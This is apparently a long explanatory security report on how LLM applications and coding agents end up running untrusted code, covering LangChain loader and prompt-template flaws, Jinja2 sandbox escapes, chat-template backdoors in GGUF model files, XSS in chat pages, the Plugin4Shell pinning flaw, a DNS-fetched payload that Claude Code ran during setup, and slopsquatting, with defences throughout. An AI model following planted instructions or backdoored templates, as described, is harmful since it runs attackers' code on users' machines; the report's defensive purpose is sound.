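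Cyata did not get LangChain's loader to run arbitrary code. The approved classes included prompt templates that use Jinja2, a template engine that can run Python, but that code could have run only if the application filled in the template after loading it. The severity score of 9.3 out of 10 reflects the risk of stolen secrets, with the effect on confidentiality rated high and the effect on integrity rated low.

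LangChain added the missing escaping in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. The fix also narrowed the classes that load accepts by default, stopped load from reading environment variables unless a developer enables this, and blocked Jinja2 templates. OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* records the same missing escape in LangChain's JavaScript version.

A second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), followed five months later. It reports that some older features still allowed every approved class when loading data, and that certain dictionaries could bypass the new escaping. An attacker might, for example, plant forged messages in a saved conversation, and the model would later read them as genuine. LangChain tightened the loader again and began retiring three of the affected features. Applications that reduced each incoming request to plain text before passing it to LangChain were unlikely to be exposed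 to the older features' overly broad loading.

### How common the flaws are

Liu and colleagues made the first systematic search in 2023 and 2024, with a tool called LLMSmith. It finds files that mention a dangerous function such as eval or exec, identifies the code that calls it, then traces the chain of callers back to a function that application developers use directly. LLMSmith took less than five seconds each on LangChain and LlamaIndex. A general-purpose tool that maps a whole codebase first had produced nothing for either after 24 hours.

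It found 51 such chains across 11 frameworks, and the researchers judged that 44 could run arbitrary code. Manual checks confirmed 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers acknowledged 17. The researchers did not count AutoGPT's two chains as vulnerabilities because AutoGPT ran the code in a container.

The researchers then attacked 51 public applications. Models sometimes pretend to have run code, so the researchers asked each application for results that a model can't plausibly guess, such as a checksum of random characters. Twenty passed this test, and 16 were vulnerable to remote code execution. In four of these, the attacker could also take full administrator control of the server. The rate of 16 in 51 understates the danger for applications that run generated code, because 13 of the others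 were broken and 10 couldn't run code. It is also weak evidence about applications in general, because the researchers picked ones likely to be vulnerable.

A chain of calls shows that a path exists, but not that an attacker's input can follow it. LLMSmith left that to manual checking. AgentFuzz, the tool in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (USENIX Security 2025), automates the search for taint-style vulnerabilities in agents, in which untrusted data reaches a dangerous function. It uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and tracks what code they reach. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends the search to flaws that need several tools in sequence, and *VIPER-MCP* (2026) extends it to servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.

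Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers read them to identify those an attacker could exploit only through a model's behaviour, and found 41. Another 75 were in software built around language models but could be exploited without the model. Together, these 116 vulnerabilities make up a dataset called LiLCVE.

Flaws that depend on model output make up about 1.4% of reported flaws in AI software, but they are unusually serious, with 21 of the 41 rated critical. The paper reports the gap with the rest of the language-model software as both 15.5 and 28.8 percentage points, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The largest group, 20 of the 41, involved running generated code or expressions. Generated database queries and agents' tool actions accounted for seven each. Reported flaws are also an imperfect count of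 real ones, partly because of policies like LlamaIndex's, which exempts experimental code.

The LiLCVE researchers also tested whether coding agents could repair the flaws. They paired five repair tools with four models and counted a repair only if it blocked every attack in the tests and kept the software working. On average, the pairs fixed 25.8% of the 41 model-dependent flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the other 75. Other differences between the groups explain part of that gap. The odds of a correct repair were 42% lower for the model-dependent flaws before adjustment, and 22% lower after the researchers controlled for repair tool, programming language, severity and year.

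Flaws involving generated code were among the easier ones to fix. The best pairing of agent and model, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 15 of these 20 flaws but only two of the seven involving database queries. Ma and colleagues suspect that generated-code flaws are easier to fix because a call to eval or exec is easy to locate. The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but blocked only part of the attack. Newer models would probably do better in every category.

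In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the program around the model in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. They gathered 446 of its published vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026. Authorisation bypass was the largest class, with 77, and command injection accounted for 30. Of the 217 vulnerabilities the researchers set aside for testing, the standard code scanner Semgrep flagged 21.7% and CodeQL, another standard scanner, flagged 13.8%. Rules written for agents raised these rates to 66.8% and 75.1%.

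Those improved figures are generous, because a scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the fix changed. On OpenClaw's current code, the custom rules produced about 3,500 warnings with each scanner. The researchers checked 25 warnings from each scanner and found three real matches (12%) in each sample. A team could use such rules to decide which code to read, but not to block code automatically. The audit covers only OpenClaw, so it can't show how common these flaws are in other agents.

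### Removing the evaluator

A failed repair in the LiLCVE tests shows why a check should examine what a query does rather than how it is worded. LlamaIndex ran model-written SQL in SQLite, a database program, and an attacker could use SQL's command for attaching another database to create files on the server. A repair agent added a filter for dangerous keywords, but it also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authoriser, which checks each action a query is about to perform. It can refuse the attachment however the attacker words the query, and still allow the harmless queries.

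Python's nearest counterpart is the audit hook, which reports sensitive actions as a program performs them. Liu and colleagues include ways to bypass it among their escape techniques. Removing eval is usually better.

Often the program only needs a value. A JSON parser can read numbers, text and lists but can't call a function, and Python's ast.literal_eval does the same for values written in Python syntax. The developer also has to decide what happens when a value doesn't parse. vLLM's parser fell back on a more permissive method, but it could have returned an error or left the value as text.

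Developers can save tables, memories and conversations in a data-only format such as JSON or CSV instead of pickle. The format alone isn't enough, since LangChain's saved data was JSON and the problem came from a loader that built objects based on one entry in that data. A safer loader reads the fields it expects, checks their types and treats everything else as plain data.

For questions about tables, a developer can write a fixed set of operations and let the model choose among them. In Vanna's case, the model could pick a chart type and two column names, and ordinary code could check that the columns exist and draw the chart. An injected instruction might then produce a misleading chart, but it couldn't run a program. However, users can only get the charts the developer thought of, and people adopt these libraries largely to avoid that limit.

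Where users do need free-form analysis, the generated code should run in a separate process that can't access the application's keys and files. A second process adds little protection if it runs under the same account with the same environment variables. Liu and colleagues suggest using Linux's controls to limit what the process can request from the operating system and how much memory and time it can use. Time limits alone are weak protection, since even the one second that Evaporate gave each generated function is enough to read a key and send it away.

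Two of the applications that resisted Liu and colleagues' attacks used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in the user's web browser, so the generated code never ran on the server. The researchers think few developers choose Pyodide because it supports fewer libraries and can make the first visit very slow, since the browser may have to download an entire Python interpreter.

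## How do templates and web pages execute model output?

A developer who has removed every eval and pickle file may still pass the model's output to a template engine or a web browser, both of which can run code. A template engine fills gaps in a prepared document, such as the spaces for a product's name and price in a page layout that an online shop reuses. Agents use the same engines to lay out reports and emails and to assemble prompts for the model.

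What stands in a gap is an expression in the engine's own small language. Jinja2, a widely used engine for Python, marks expressions with double curly braces. Suppose the model's output contains a sum in braces:

```python
from jinja2 import Template

output = "{{ 7 * 7 }}"    # text from the model

Template("Summary: {{ text }}").render(text=output)   # Summary: {{ 7 * 7 }}
Template("Summary: " + output).render()               # Summary: 49
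```

In the first call, the template is fixed and the model's output only fills a placeholder, so the reader sees the braces. In the second, the developer joins the output to the template before the engine parses it, so the engine evaluates the sum. Ordinary summaries contain no braces and look the same either way, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years. *An Assessment of the Overlooked Dangers of Template Engines* (Pisu, Maiorca and Giacinto, 2024) uses the same sum and compares the mistake to building a database query by pasting in a user's text. When the engine runs on a server and the text comes from an attacker, this is called server-side template injection.

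Some applications deliberately use model output as a template. A company might have a model write a marketing email with placeholders, which the template engine replaces with each customer's name. A malicious instruction in the material the model read could then lead it to add another expression, which the engine would run. Adversa AI lists reports and emails that an agent writes for a template engine as a route to ASI05.

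### From a dot to the operating system

Template engines are dangerous because most of them let templates read attributes and call functions, as well as do arithmetic. Attributes are values attached to an object and written after a dot. Pisu and colleagues show why developers want these features, using the example of a page that greets premium members differently. The server passes in one user object, and the template reads the name and calls the function that checks for membership. Without these features, the developer would have to write that logic on the server and pass in every value separately.

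But Python also gives every object internal attributes, including the links between types that let code bypass filters around eval. A template can follow those links from any value, even an empty string, so the developer doesn't have to pass in anything sensitive. A more direct route goes through an object's class, which links to its functions. A function links to the global names of the file that defined it, including any modules the file imported. On a web server, those often include the module that starts other programs. By either route, a template that can make one call at the end can run any command that the server's account can run.

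Pisu and colleagues examined 34 template engines in eight programming languages. Only three offered no way to run arbitrary code: Django's, Pyratemp and Go's html/template. The other 31 allowed it or had once allowed it, sometimes through a tag meant for running code. These figures show how bad an injection would be in each engine, but not how many applications have one. Uber in 2016 and Shopify in 2018 each paid $10,000 for a report of template injection that led to remote code execution.

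Every attack that went through an object's attributes needed a function call. A template engine that forbids function calls therefore blocks these attacks, but its users lose much of what they wanted from templates.

### What a sandboxed template environment blocks

Jinja2 has a sandboxed environment for untrusted templates. The sandbox is a set of checks inside the template engine, and templates still run in the application's own process. According to Jinja's *Sandbox* documentation, the sandbox checks each attribute a template accesses and raises an error if the name starts with an underscore, as Python's internal attributes do, or is on a list of other internal names. It can also intercept method calls and string formatting. A stricter version stops templates from changing lists and dictionaries.

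The sandbox allows calls to any function it receives unless the developer has marked that function as unsafe. If an object passed to the template has a method for deleting records, the template can call it. The documentation advises developers to pass in only the data a template needs, and to limit memory and processor time, because a short template can produce an enormous amount of text. vLLM, the model server from the eval example, had this resource problem, though the flaw didn't let attackers run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) describes how anyone able to send their own template with a request could take the service down.

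The sandbox's checks have also had gaps. Python strings have a function called format that can follow attributes, so the sandbox has to catch calls to it. Until version 3.1.5, released in December 2024, it missed indirect calls, in which a template stored a reference to the function and let another part of the engine call it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026) rates that flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Less than three months later, version 3.1.6 closed another path to the same function, through a filter that looks up attributes. Either gap let whoever controlled the template run any Python code. NVD's *CVE-2025-27516*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms this for the second gap.

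Jinja's release history, *Changes*, also records a fix in version 3.1.5 for a flaw involving template names that contained formatting syntax. The flaw was in Jinja2's compiler, so the sandbox did not protect against it. However, the attacker had to control both the template's file name and its content, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026).

Jinjava, a Java engine with similar syntax, had the same kind of flaws. Its loops read object properties without applying the sandbox's restrictions, and templates could use JSON deserialization to instantiate forbidden classes. Mondoo, a security vendor, lists both under CVE-2026-25526, which the project has patched.

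Like the filters around eval, these sandboxes fail if they leave a single route unblocked. Pisu and colleagues found that many engines got a sandbox only after someone published an attack. A sandbox is still much better than none, provided the operator keeps the engine up to date and doesn't rely on the sandbox alone.

### Prompt templates

A prompt template is a prompt with gaps, such as "Answer this question: {question}". LangChain published an advisory about its prompt templates on November 20, 2025, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026) reproduces the advisory in full.

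LangChain supports three template formats, and the clear vulnerability was in the simplest, which follows Python's string formatting. Each placeholder in this format should have contained only a variable name. LangChain extracted the names with a Python function that returns everything in the placeholder, including dots and square brackets, and didn't check the result. A template could therefore read the attributes of any object the application passed in.

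An attacker gained little if the application passed in plain text. If it passed in chat message objects, a template could reach any keys in the environment variables, but it couldn't call functions. The advisory reports exposed data and mentions more severe attacks only as a possibility, so its severity score of 8.3 out of 10 isn't evidence of remote code execution.

The flaw affected only applications that took the template itself from an untrusted source. Untrusted text in the gaps was safe, and most applications hard-code their templates or don't use any. Agent developers can still expose an application to the flaw by accident if they paste a fetched web page into a prompt and then give LangChain the whole string as a template, because any braces in the page become gaps to fill.

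LangChain versions 0.3.80 and 1.0.7 accept only plain names in the simple format. LangChain also limited templates in Mustache, the second format, to looking inside dictionaries, lists and tuples. It blocked all attribute access in Jinja2 templates too, but that broke existing templates, and LangChain restored the old behaviour in version 1.1.3 because it held that Jinja2 templates should come only from trusted sources. In April 2026 a follow-up, OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026), reported that the check on names didn't cover dictionary and image templates and missed placeholders nested inside formatting instructions. Versions 0.3.84 and 1.2.28 fixed both problems.

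### Chat templates inside model files

An application's developer chooses its prompt templates, but a chat template comes with the model. A model's input is a single sequence of text, so the software that runs the model has to combine the system, user and assistant messages into one sequence, with markers placed as they were in training. The chat template, usually a Jinja2 program, does this at every request. In GGUF, a common format that packs a whole model into one file, the template is stored with the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Volunteers often repackage models into GGUF files, and anyone who does so can change the template.

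llama-cpp-python, a library for running such files, used to render their templates in ordinary Jinja2 with no sandbox. The researcher behind OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) replaced the template in a copy of a small Qwen model, and code in the new template ran when a user loaded the file and sent the model a message. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw in May 2024. LiteLLM, which gives applications a single interface to many models, had a similar flaw that year, with the template in a configuration file instead, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-387* (2026) records.

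The same mistake appeared two years later in SGLang, a program that serves models to many users at once. On April 20, 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, disclosed that SGLang's service for ranking documents by relevance to a query rendered chat templates without a sandbox. The maintainers hadn't replied to CERT/CC, so there was no patch that day. CERT/CC recommended Jinja2's stricter sandbox, and according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, SGLang adopted it on April 29, for version 0.5.11.

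The attacker's code arrives in the model file, and any request to this service triggers it, including an employee's. Refusing model files from unknown publishers would therefore protect an operator better than restricting who can send requests, although CERT/CC considers servers that expose the service to untrusted networks most at risk.

In all these cases, a stranger wrote the template and it ran before the model produced any output, so checking that output would not have helped. LangChain's advisories don't describe a model writing the hostile template either, so an attack through the marketing email remains plausible but has no documented victims.

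A sandbox stops a chat template from running Python, but it can't stop the template from changing the prompt, which is its normal function. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to existing templates. These lines put a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's own instructions only when the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase. Across 18 models, the phrase cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. A different hidden instruction made models include the attacker's web addresses more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no change when the phrase was absent.

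The hidden instruction can still lead to code execution if an agent uses the model. Fogel and colleagues loaded an altered model into OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, and the model put malicious code into software intended for other people.

An operator can compare a downloaded template with the one the model's original developer published. Fogel and colleagues provide a tool for this but doubt that it would work for a whole platform, because many companies change templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. But according to their paper, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, hosted only 3,130 distinct chat templates across more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. That seems few enough for people to review. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, an application for running models, had committed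 to a fix when the paper came out.

### When the browser runs the answer

Most people read an agent's answers on a web page. Web pages are written in HTML, which uses tags in angle brackets to mark headings, links and images, and can also contain scripts. If a chat page inserts the model's answer as HTML, the browser runs any script in the answer as if the site's developer had written it. Web developers call this cross-site scripting (XSS).

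Like the other attacks, this one can begin with a hostile document. An agent reads the document and repeats a piece of its HTML in a summary, and the user's browser runs the script in that HTML. Because the script runs in the user's session, it can read the conversation and send requests to the site as that user. On a page where people approve an agent's commands, the script might also be able to press the approval button, in which case a flaw in the page would lead to code execution on whichever machine the agent controls.

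By itself, the script can't open the server's files or start programs on the user's computer, because browsers confine scripts to the page. Adversa AI leaves XSS out of ASI05 for this reason.

Many chat pages have the model write Markdown, a simpler notation in which asterisks make text bold, and convert it to HTML. This offers limited protection, because Markdown allows raw HTML and some converters pass it through. A link can also contain a script in place of a web address. An image can leak data without a script, because the browser fetches it from the address in the model's output, and that address can include words from the conversation.

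Diagrams raise similar problems. Models often write them in a text notation such as Mermaid, and a library on the page draws the picture. Labels may contain HTML and shapes may contain links, depending on the library's settings. The usual picture format, SVG, can also contain scripts.

Ma and colleagues found 41 flaws that depend on a model's behaviour, four of which involved unsafe rendering of its output. Four cases are too few to judge reliably how common such flaws are, but rendering was one of three categories in which automated repair tools often fixed nothing. Cross-site scripting that does not depend on a model was also among the most common weaknesses in the rest of the language-model software they studied.

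### Desktop applications

Many desktop applications, including VS Code, are web pages that run in their own window. Electron, a popular framework for building them, combines a browser with Node.js, which lets JavaScript open files and start programs. If the page that shows the model's answer can use Node.js, so can a script in the answer, and cross-site scripting becomes code execution on the user's machine.

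Current versions of Electron block pages from using Node.js by default. But an application still has to save files and start tools, so its developer gives the page a few functions that pass requests to a more privileged part of the program. A script in the model's output can call those functions too. The risk is small if a function only saves the user's colour scheme, but a function that runs any command it receives removes the protection. Agent applications are especially likely to need a function like this, because people install them to run commands.

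### Defences

The best and easiest defence against template injection is to keep templates in the application's own files and pass model output in only as values, so the engine never interprets anything the model wrote as template code.

Where users or models have to write templates, a logic-free engine is safer than a sandboxed one. It only substitutes values for names and can't call functions, so there is much less to check. An engine known as logic-free can still be unsafe. Mustache has that reputation, but LangChain's version could read the attributes of arbitrary objects until the November 2025 fix. LangChain now recommends its two simpler formats for untrusted templates. With such formats, it also helps to pass in plain text and numbers instead of objects. This doesn't protect unsandboxed Jinja2, where an attack can start from even an empty string.

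A fixed template protects the server but not necessarily the browser. Jinja2 produces text without interpreting any JavaScript in it, so the safe call in the arithmetic example would pass a script through unchanged. The application has to escape the output, which in HTML means replacing special characters with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text.

The right escaping depends on where the text ends up. Between two tags, replacing angle brackets and ampersands is enough. In a link, the application must also check that the address starts with http or https, because an address that runs a script may contain no characters that need escaping. Inside a JavaScript block, the text needs JavaScript escaping instead of HTML escaping. Go's html/template detects the context and chooses the escaping itself, so developers don't have to make a choice they often get wrong.

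Escaping everything would also remove formatting that users like, such as bold text and tables. A page that displays formatting needs a sanitizer, a program that parses the HTML and keeps only the tags and attributes on a list of harmless ones. The sanitizer has to run after the Markdown converter, because the converter produces the HTML that the browser reads. A filter that only removes script tags isn't enough, because ordinary tags can have attributes that run code, for example when an image fails to load.

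A content security policy limits the damage when a sanitizer misses something. The server sends the policy with the page to specify which scripts the browser may run and where it may load images from. A strict policy blocks scripts inserted into the page, and a short list of allowed image sources stops data from leaking through image requests. The sanitizer is still necessary because an answer could display a fake login form without any script.

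Some answers are meant to contain scripts, such as a small game or interactive chart the user asked for. The page can show these in an isolated frame from a separate web address, where the scripts run without access to the user's session. A desktop application can do the same, as long as it doesn't give the frame access to functions that save files or run commands.

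## When is code that an agent downloads dangerous?

Agents download code written by strangers, including packages, plugins and whole repositories (project folders with their history). This code becomes dangerous when a program runs it before anyone has checked it. Saving it to disk does no harm, but many everyday tools also run it as part of the download.

### How fetching becomes running

A package is reusable code that a project borrows. JavaScript developers get most of theirs from a public registry called npm, and Python developers from one called PyPI. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews first-time uploads. When an agent installs an npm package, npm may run a script that came with it. Legitimate packages use these scripts for tasks such as compiling a component for the user's machine. Python's installer, pip, sometimes has to run a package's build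 code for the same reason. A malicious package can therefore run its author's code before anyone has opened the files.

The security vendor Checkmarx notes in its documentation, *Developer Assist for AI Coding Assistants*, that traditional scanners examine code only after somebody has written or committed it. By then, an install script may already have read the developer's keys. Even a package without an install script runs its code once the project loads it, which may be only minutes after installation, when a coding agent runs the tests.

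Projects also receive packages that nobody working on them chose. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library with about 100 million downloads a week. The attackers published a malicious package and, minutes later, two new versions of Axios that depended on it. They added only one line to Axios's list of dependencies.

Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, has settings that name other programs to run. A normal download of a repository doesn't include the sender's settings file, but a zip file or shared folder can. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight configuration flaws that let a received repository run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no patch when the article came out.

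Plugins extend the agent itself. A plugin may contain skills, which are written instructions for a type of task, often with scripts attached. It may also contain hooks, which are commands that the agent's program runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Because hooks run without a decision by the model, the model's ability to refuse bad commands offers no protection against them. Red Hat (2026), in its advice on Claude Code plugins, notes that everything in a plugin runs outside a sandbox with the user's full permissions. A skill can call a command that calls a script that contacts an outside server, even though the user agreed only to the original install.

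How much a person sees of what an agent installs and runs depends on how much freedom the agent has. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding systems into six levels of autonomy. At the fourth, the agent starts to run commands and install packages, but a person supervising the session can still approve individual commands. At the fifth, the person reviews only the finished result, such as a proposed change to the project, which may show no trace of damage done by an install script.

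### Plugin4Shell

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where to fetch each plugin, often a Git repository. If the catalogue only names the repository, anyone who reinstalls the plugin gets whatever its owner last put there. Pinning is meant to prevent this. The marketplace reviews one commit, which is a saved version of the project, and records its hash. The agent should then install that version even if the owner later changes the repository. Git computes the 40-character hash from the commit's contents, so a change to any file produces a different hash. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent describes pinned plugins as immune to later changes in the repository.

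On September 17, 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reported that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not check what they had installed. They requested the pinned commit from Git and used whatever it returned. But a repository's owner can give a branch, which is a movable label for a line of work, a name that looks exactly like a commit's hash. When a branch and a commit had the same name, Git used the branch. The owner could therefore swap in different code, and the agent would still report a clean install of the reviewed version. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then looked it up under one of Git's internal names, which the owner could also give to a branch.

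According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix is one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which commit it has and stops if that isn't the pinned one.

An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. That could be a dishonest author, somebody with a maintainer's stolen password, or the new owner of a project that changed hands. AIR Security had earlier reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents, so this kind of control seems to be within reach. (The company sells a filtered plugin marketplace, and the counts are its own.)

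AIR Security calls the attack "zero-click". The victim must already have the plugin, but Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Sakis, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). A user who installed a clean plugin could later receive a hostile version without doing anything.

The version of the attack that used a hash as a branch name worked only on plugins hosted outside GitHub, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own server, because GitHub rejects such names. AIR Security's figure of millions of vulnerable agents therefore seems to count everyone who uses the four products, though far fewer people probably had an exposed plugin. Its researchers reply that the agents officially support those other hosts, and that limiting a marketplace to GitHub does not protect against Gemini CLI's version of the flaw.

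Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR Security's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

| Agent | Fixed version | Evidence for the status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR Security, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR Security verified it on August 12 |
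| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry describes a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on August 4 that it is retiring the product and won't patch it |

Sakis found only one response from GitHub, which said that its platform blocks the branch names. That doesn't help Copilot users whose plugins come from elsewhere. Digital Matters found no public vulnerability number and no vendor advisory, so a company that relies on vulnerability databases or release notes to decide when to update Claude Code would have had no reason to hurry. Nobody had reported a real attack by late September.

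In November, GitHub gave administrators a setting that requires Copilot's skills, hooks and extensions to come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. A company that uses the setting has one route to control instead of several, but it also depends more on each plugin being the version somebody reviewed, and the check for that is missing.

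### A repository with nothing to find

The malicious code in Plugin4Shell was in the plugin's repository, where a scanner could have found it. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes an attack whose code is not stored in the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht work on 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. They wanted to know whether someone who controls only a public repository could use such an attack to run code on the machine of anyone who opens the repository with Claude Code.

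The researchers asked Claude Code to get the project running. It read the setup notes, installed the requirements and tried to start the program. The program failed with an error message naming a setup command to run first, as plenty of legitimate software does. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script that looked up a setting on the internet and executed whatever came back. The script received a command that gave the researchers a live connection to the machine under the developer's own account, with access to every key stored there. The developer's terminal showed two ordinary setup messages.

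The script made its lookup through DNS, the system that translates site names into addresses. DNS records can also hold free text, and most networks let DNS lookups through. The malicious code was in the DNS record, so a scanner searching the repository for known malicious code would find no match, and network monitoring software would register a routine lookup. Scanning the record as well would show only its contents at that moment, and its owner can change them at any time without changing the repository.

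The setup script is in the repository, and it contains a line that executes text from the network. A reviewer who opened the script and knew what to look for would notice that line. A scanner could flag it too, although it would also flag many genuine installers that download and run code. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore overstate their case when they write that no scanner would ever catch this and no human reviewer would ever see it.

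Their post describes one demonstration and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on Claude Code. A person following the same setup notes by hand would also have run the attacker's command. But a person might have opened the script first, while the agent treated the error as another problem to fix.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. Showing the scripts is feasible, but showing what they will fetch is harder because the agent would have to fetch it first, and the server may return something different when the script fetches it again. The agent could instead save the first download and run only that copy, but it would have to intercept the script's network traffic to do so.

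### Packages that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Usually the install fails, but if an attacker has registered the name, it succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

The best recent measurement of how often models invent package names comes from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026. The share of mentioned packages that did not exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript. Churilov checked the names against the live registries in two rounds in November and compared creation dates, so a name registered after the model invented it still counted as invented.

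Churilov reused the questions from Spracklen and colleagues' study of 16 older models, in which commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, was at 4.8%, so the gap between the best open and commercial models has closed. The commercial models have hardly improved, since GPT-4 Turbo was already at 3.59% in the earlier study. Churilov also removed several kinds of false positive, such as correct code in which a package's import name differs from its registered name. This lowered every rate in the new test by about a fifth, but the older figures were not corrected this way.

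All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of them can reach users of four AI companies. Some of the names can't be registered, including four in a section of npm reserved for an organisation. More than half differ by one character from the name of a real package, which makes them hard to notice in a list.

So far, few attackers seem to have taken the opportunity. Within about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to protect people. If the registered names appeared as often as the other invented names, roughly one package mention in 2,000 was of a name that somebody later registered. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries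 removed it.

Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names online for those six months, which allowed a test of whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Packages appeared under 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, which is about the same rate. The test could have detected only a large increase.

These figures come from models answering questions without tools, so they don't show how often agents install invented packages. An agent can search the registry first, and it gets an error if it tries to install a package that doesn't exist. That should prevent many mistakes, but the agent no longer gets an error once an attacker registers the name.

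Attackers can also target real packages. Tencent (2026) warns that attackers could study which dependencies a given model tends to add in particular situations, then poison those packages or exploit their known flaws. Its researchers built and distribute a plugin that checks an agent's choices before anything runs.

### What each control would have stopped

Developers had good controls for downloaded code before agents existed. Each covers only some of these attacks:

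| Control | Plugin4Shell | 0DIN's repository | Invented package | Poisoned Axios release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the hash after download | Stops it | No effect | No effect on a first install | No effect on a new version |
| Strict lockfile | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the agent can't edit the file | Stops it if the file is older |
| No install scripts | No effect | No effect | Delays it at most | Stops it |
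| Private registry | Stops it if the registry keeps its own copy | No effect | Stops it if unknown names fail | Stops it if new versions wait for review |
| Disposable environment | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

A hash check needs a trusted hash to compare with. Plugin4Shell is the ideal case because the marketplace had already recorded one and the agents only had to use it. 0DIN's repository would pass the check because it was exactly what its owner had published. An agent can also record a hash for each plugin file at review and check the files against those hashes every time it loads the plugin, which also catches changes made on the user's own disk.

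A lockfile lists the exact version and hash of every package in a project, including those that other packages bring in. In strict mode, the installer refuses anything else. But an agent that adds a package normally updates the lockfile too. If the agent invented the package's name and an attacker has registered it, the lockfile then records the hash of the attacker's package as correct. The lockfile helps against invented names only if someone other than the agent has to approve changes to it.

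Install scripts are easy to turn off. npm has a setting for it, and pip can accept only prebuilt packages, which run no code during installation. Some packages then fail to install and need exceptions. Turning off install scripts would have stopped the Axios attack, because the malicious package ran only through its install script and Axios's own code never loaded it. If the project does load the malicious package, the setting only allows time to inspect it before its code runs, which helps little if the agent runs the tests right after installation. The setting would not have affected 0DIN's attack, in which the agent ran the setup script as a separate command, and it doesn't cover plugin hooks.

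A private registry offers only packages that a company has approved, so a package name that an agent invents produces an error even if an attacker has registered it publicly. This protection fails if the registry forwards unknown names to npm or PyPI. Delaying new releases for a few days also gives other people time to discover malicious ones. A company can run a plugin marketplace the same way, provided it stores the reviewed code itself. A private catalogue that only points to outside repositories would have been as exposed to Plugin4Shell as a public one.

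Once the agent has decided to run the setup command, only a disposable environment, a temporary machine or container that the operator deletes after the task, limits the damage from 0DIN's attack. The attacker's code still runs there, but it can't read keys or personal files that the operator never put in, and egress control could block its connection back to the attacker. The whole agent has to run inside the environment, because a plugin's hooks run wherever the agent does. Deleting the environment doesn't undo changes to the project, though. If the attacker's code altered a test or build script and the developer keeps the agent's work, the altered file next runs on the developer's own machine.

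## Are structured tool calls safer than letting the agent write code?

An agent can run a hostile setup script only if it has a way to execute code. An operator could therefore remove the shell and the interpreter and let the agent act only through structured tool calls to functions that a developer wrote in advance. This often makes an agent safer because those functions limit what it can do. The format of the calls adds little safety, and an agent that writes programs has much the same limits if its programs can reach only the same functions.

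### One task, done both ways

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of someone asking which members of a 20-person team went over their travel budget. The agent has one tool to list the team, one to fetch a person's expenses and one to look up the spending limit for a job level.

With tool calls, the model requests the team list, then each person's expenses, then the limits. Every result goes into the model's record, including about 2,000 expense items, and the model has to add them up itself. With a code action, the model writes one program. This is a simplified version:

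```python
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        print(person["name"], spent, limit)
```

The program calls the same tools, does the arithmetic, and returns only the two or three people who overspent, so the expense items never reach the model.

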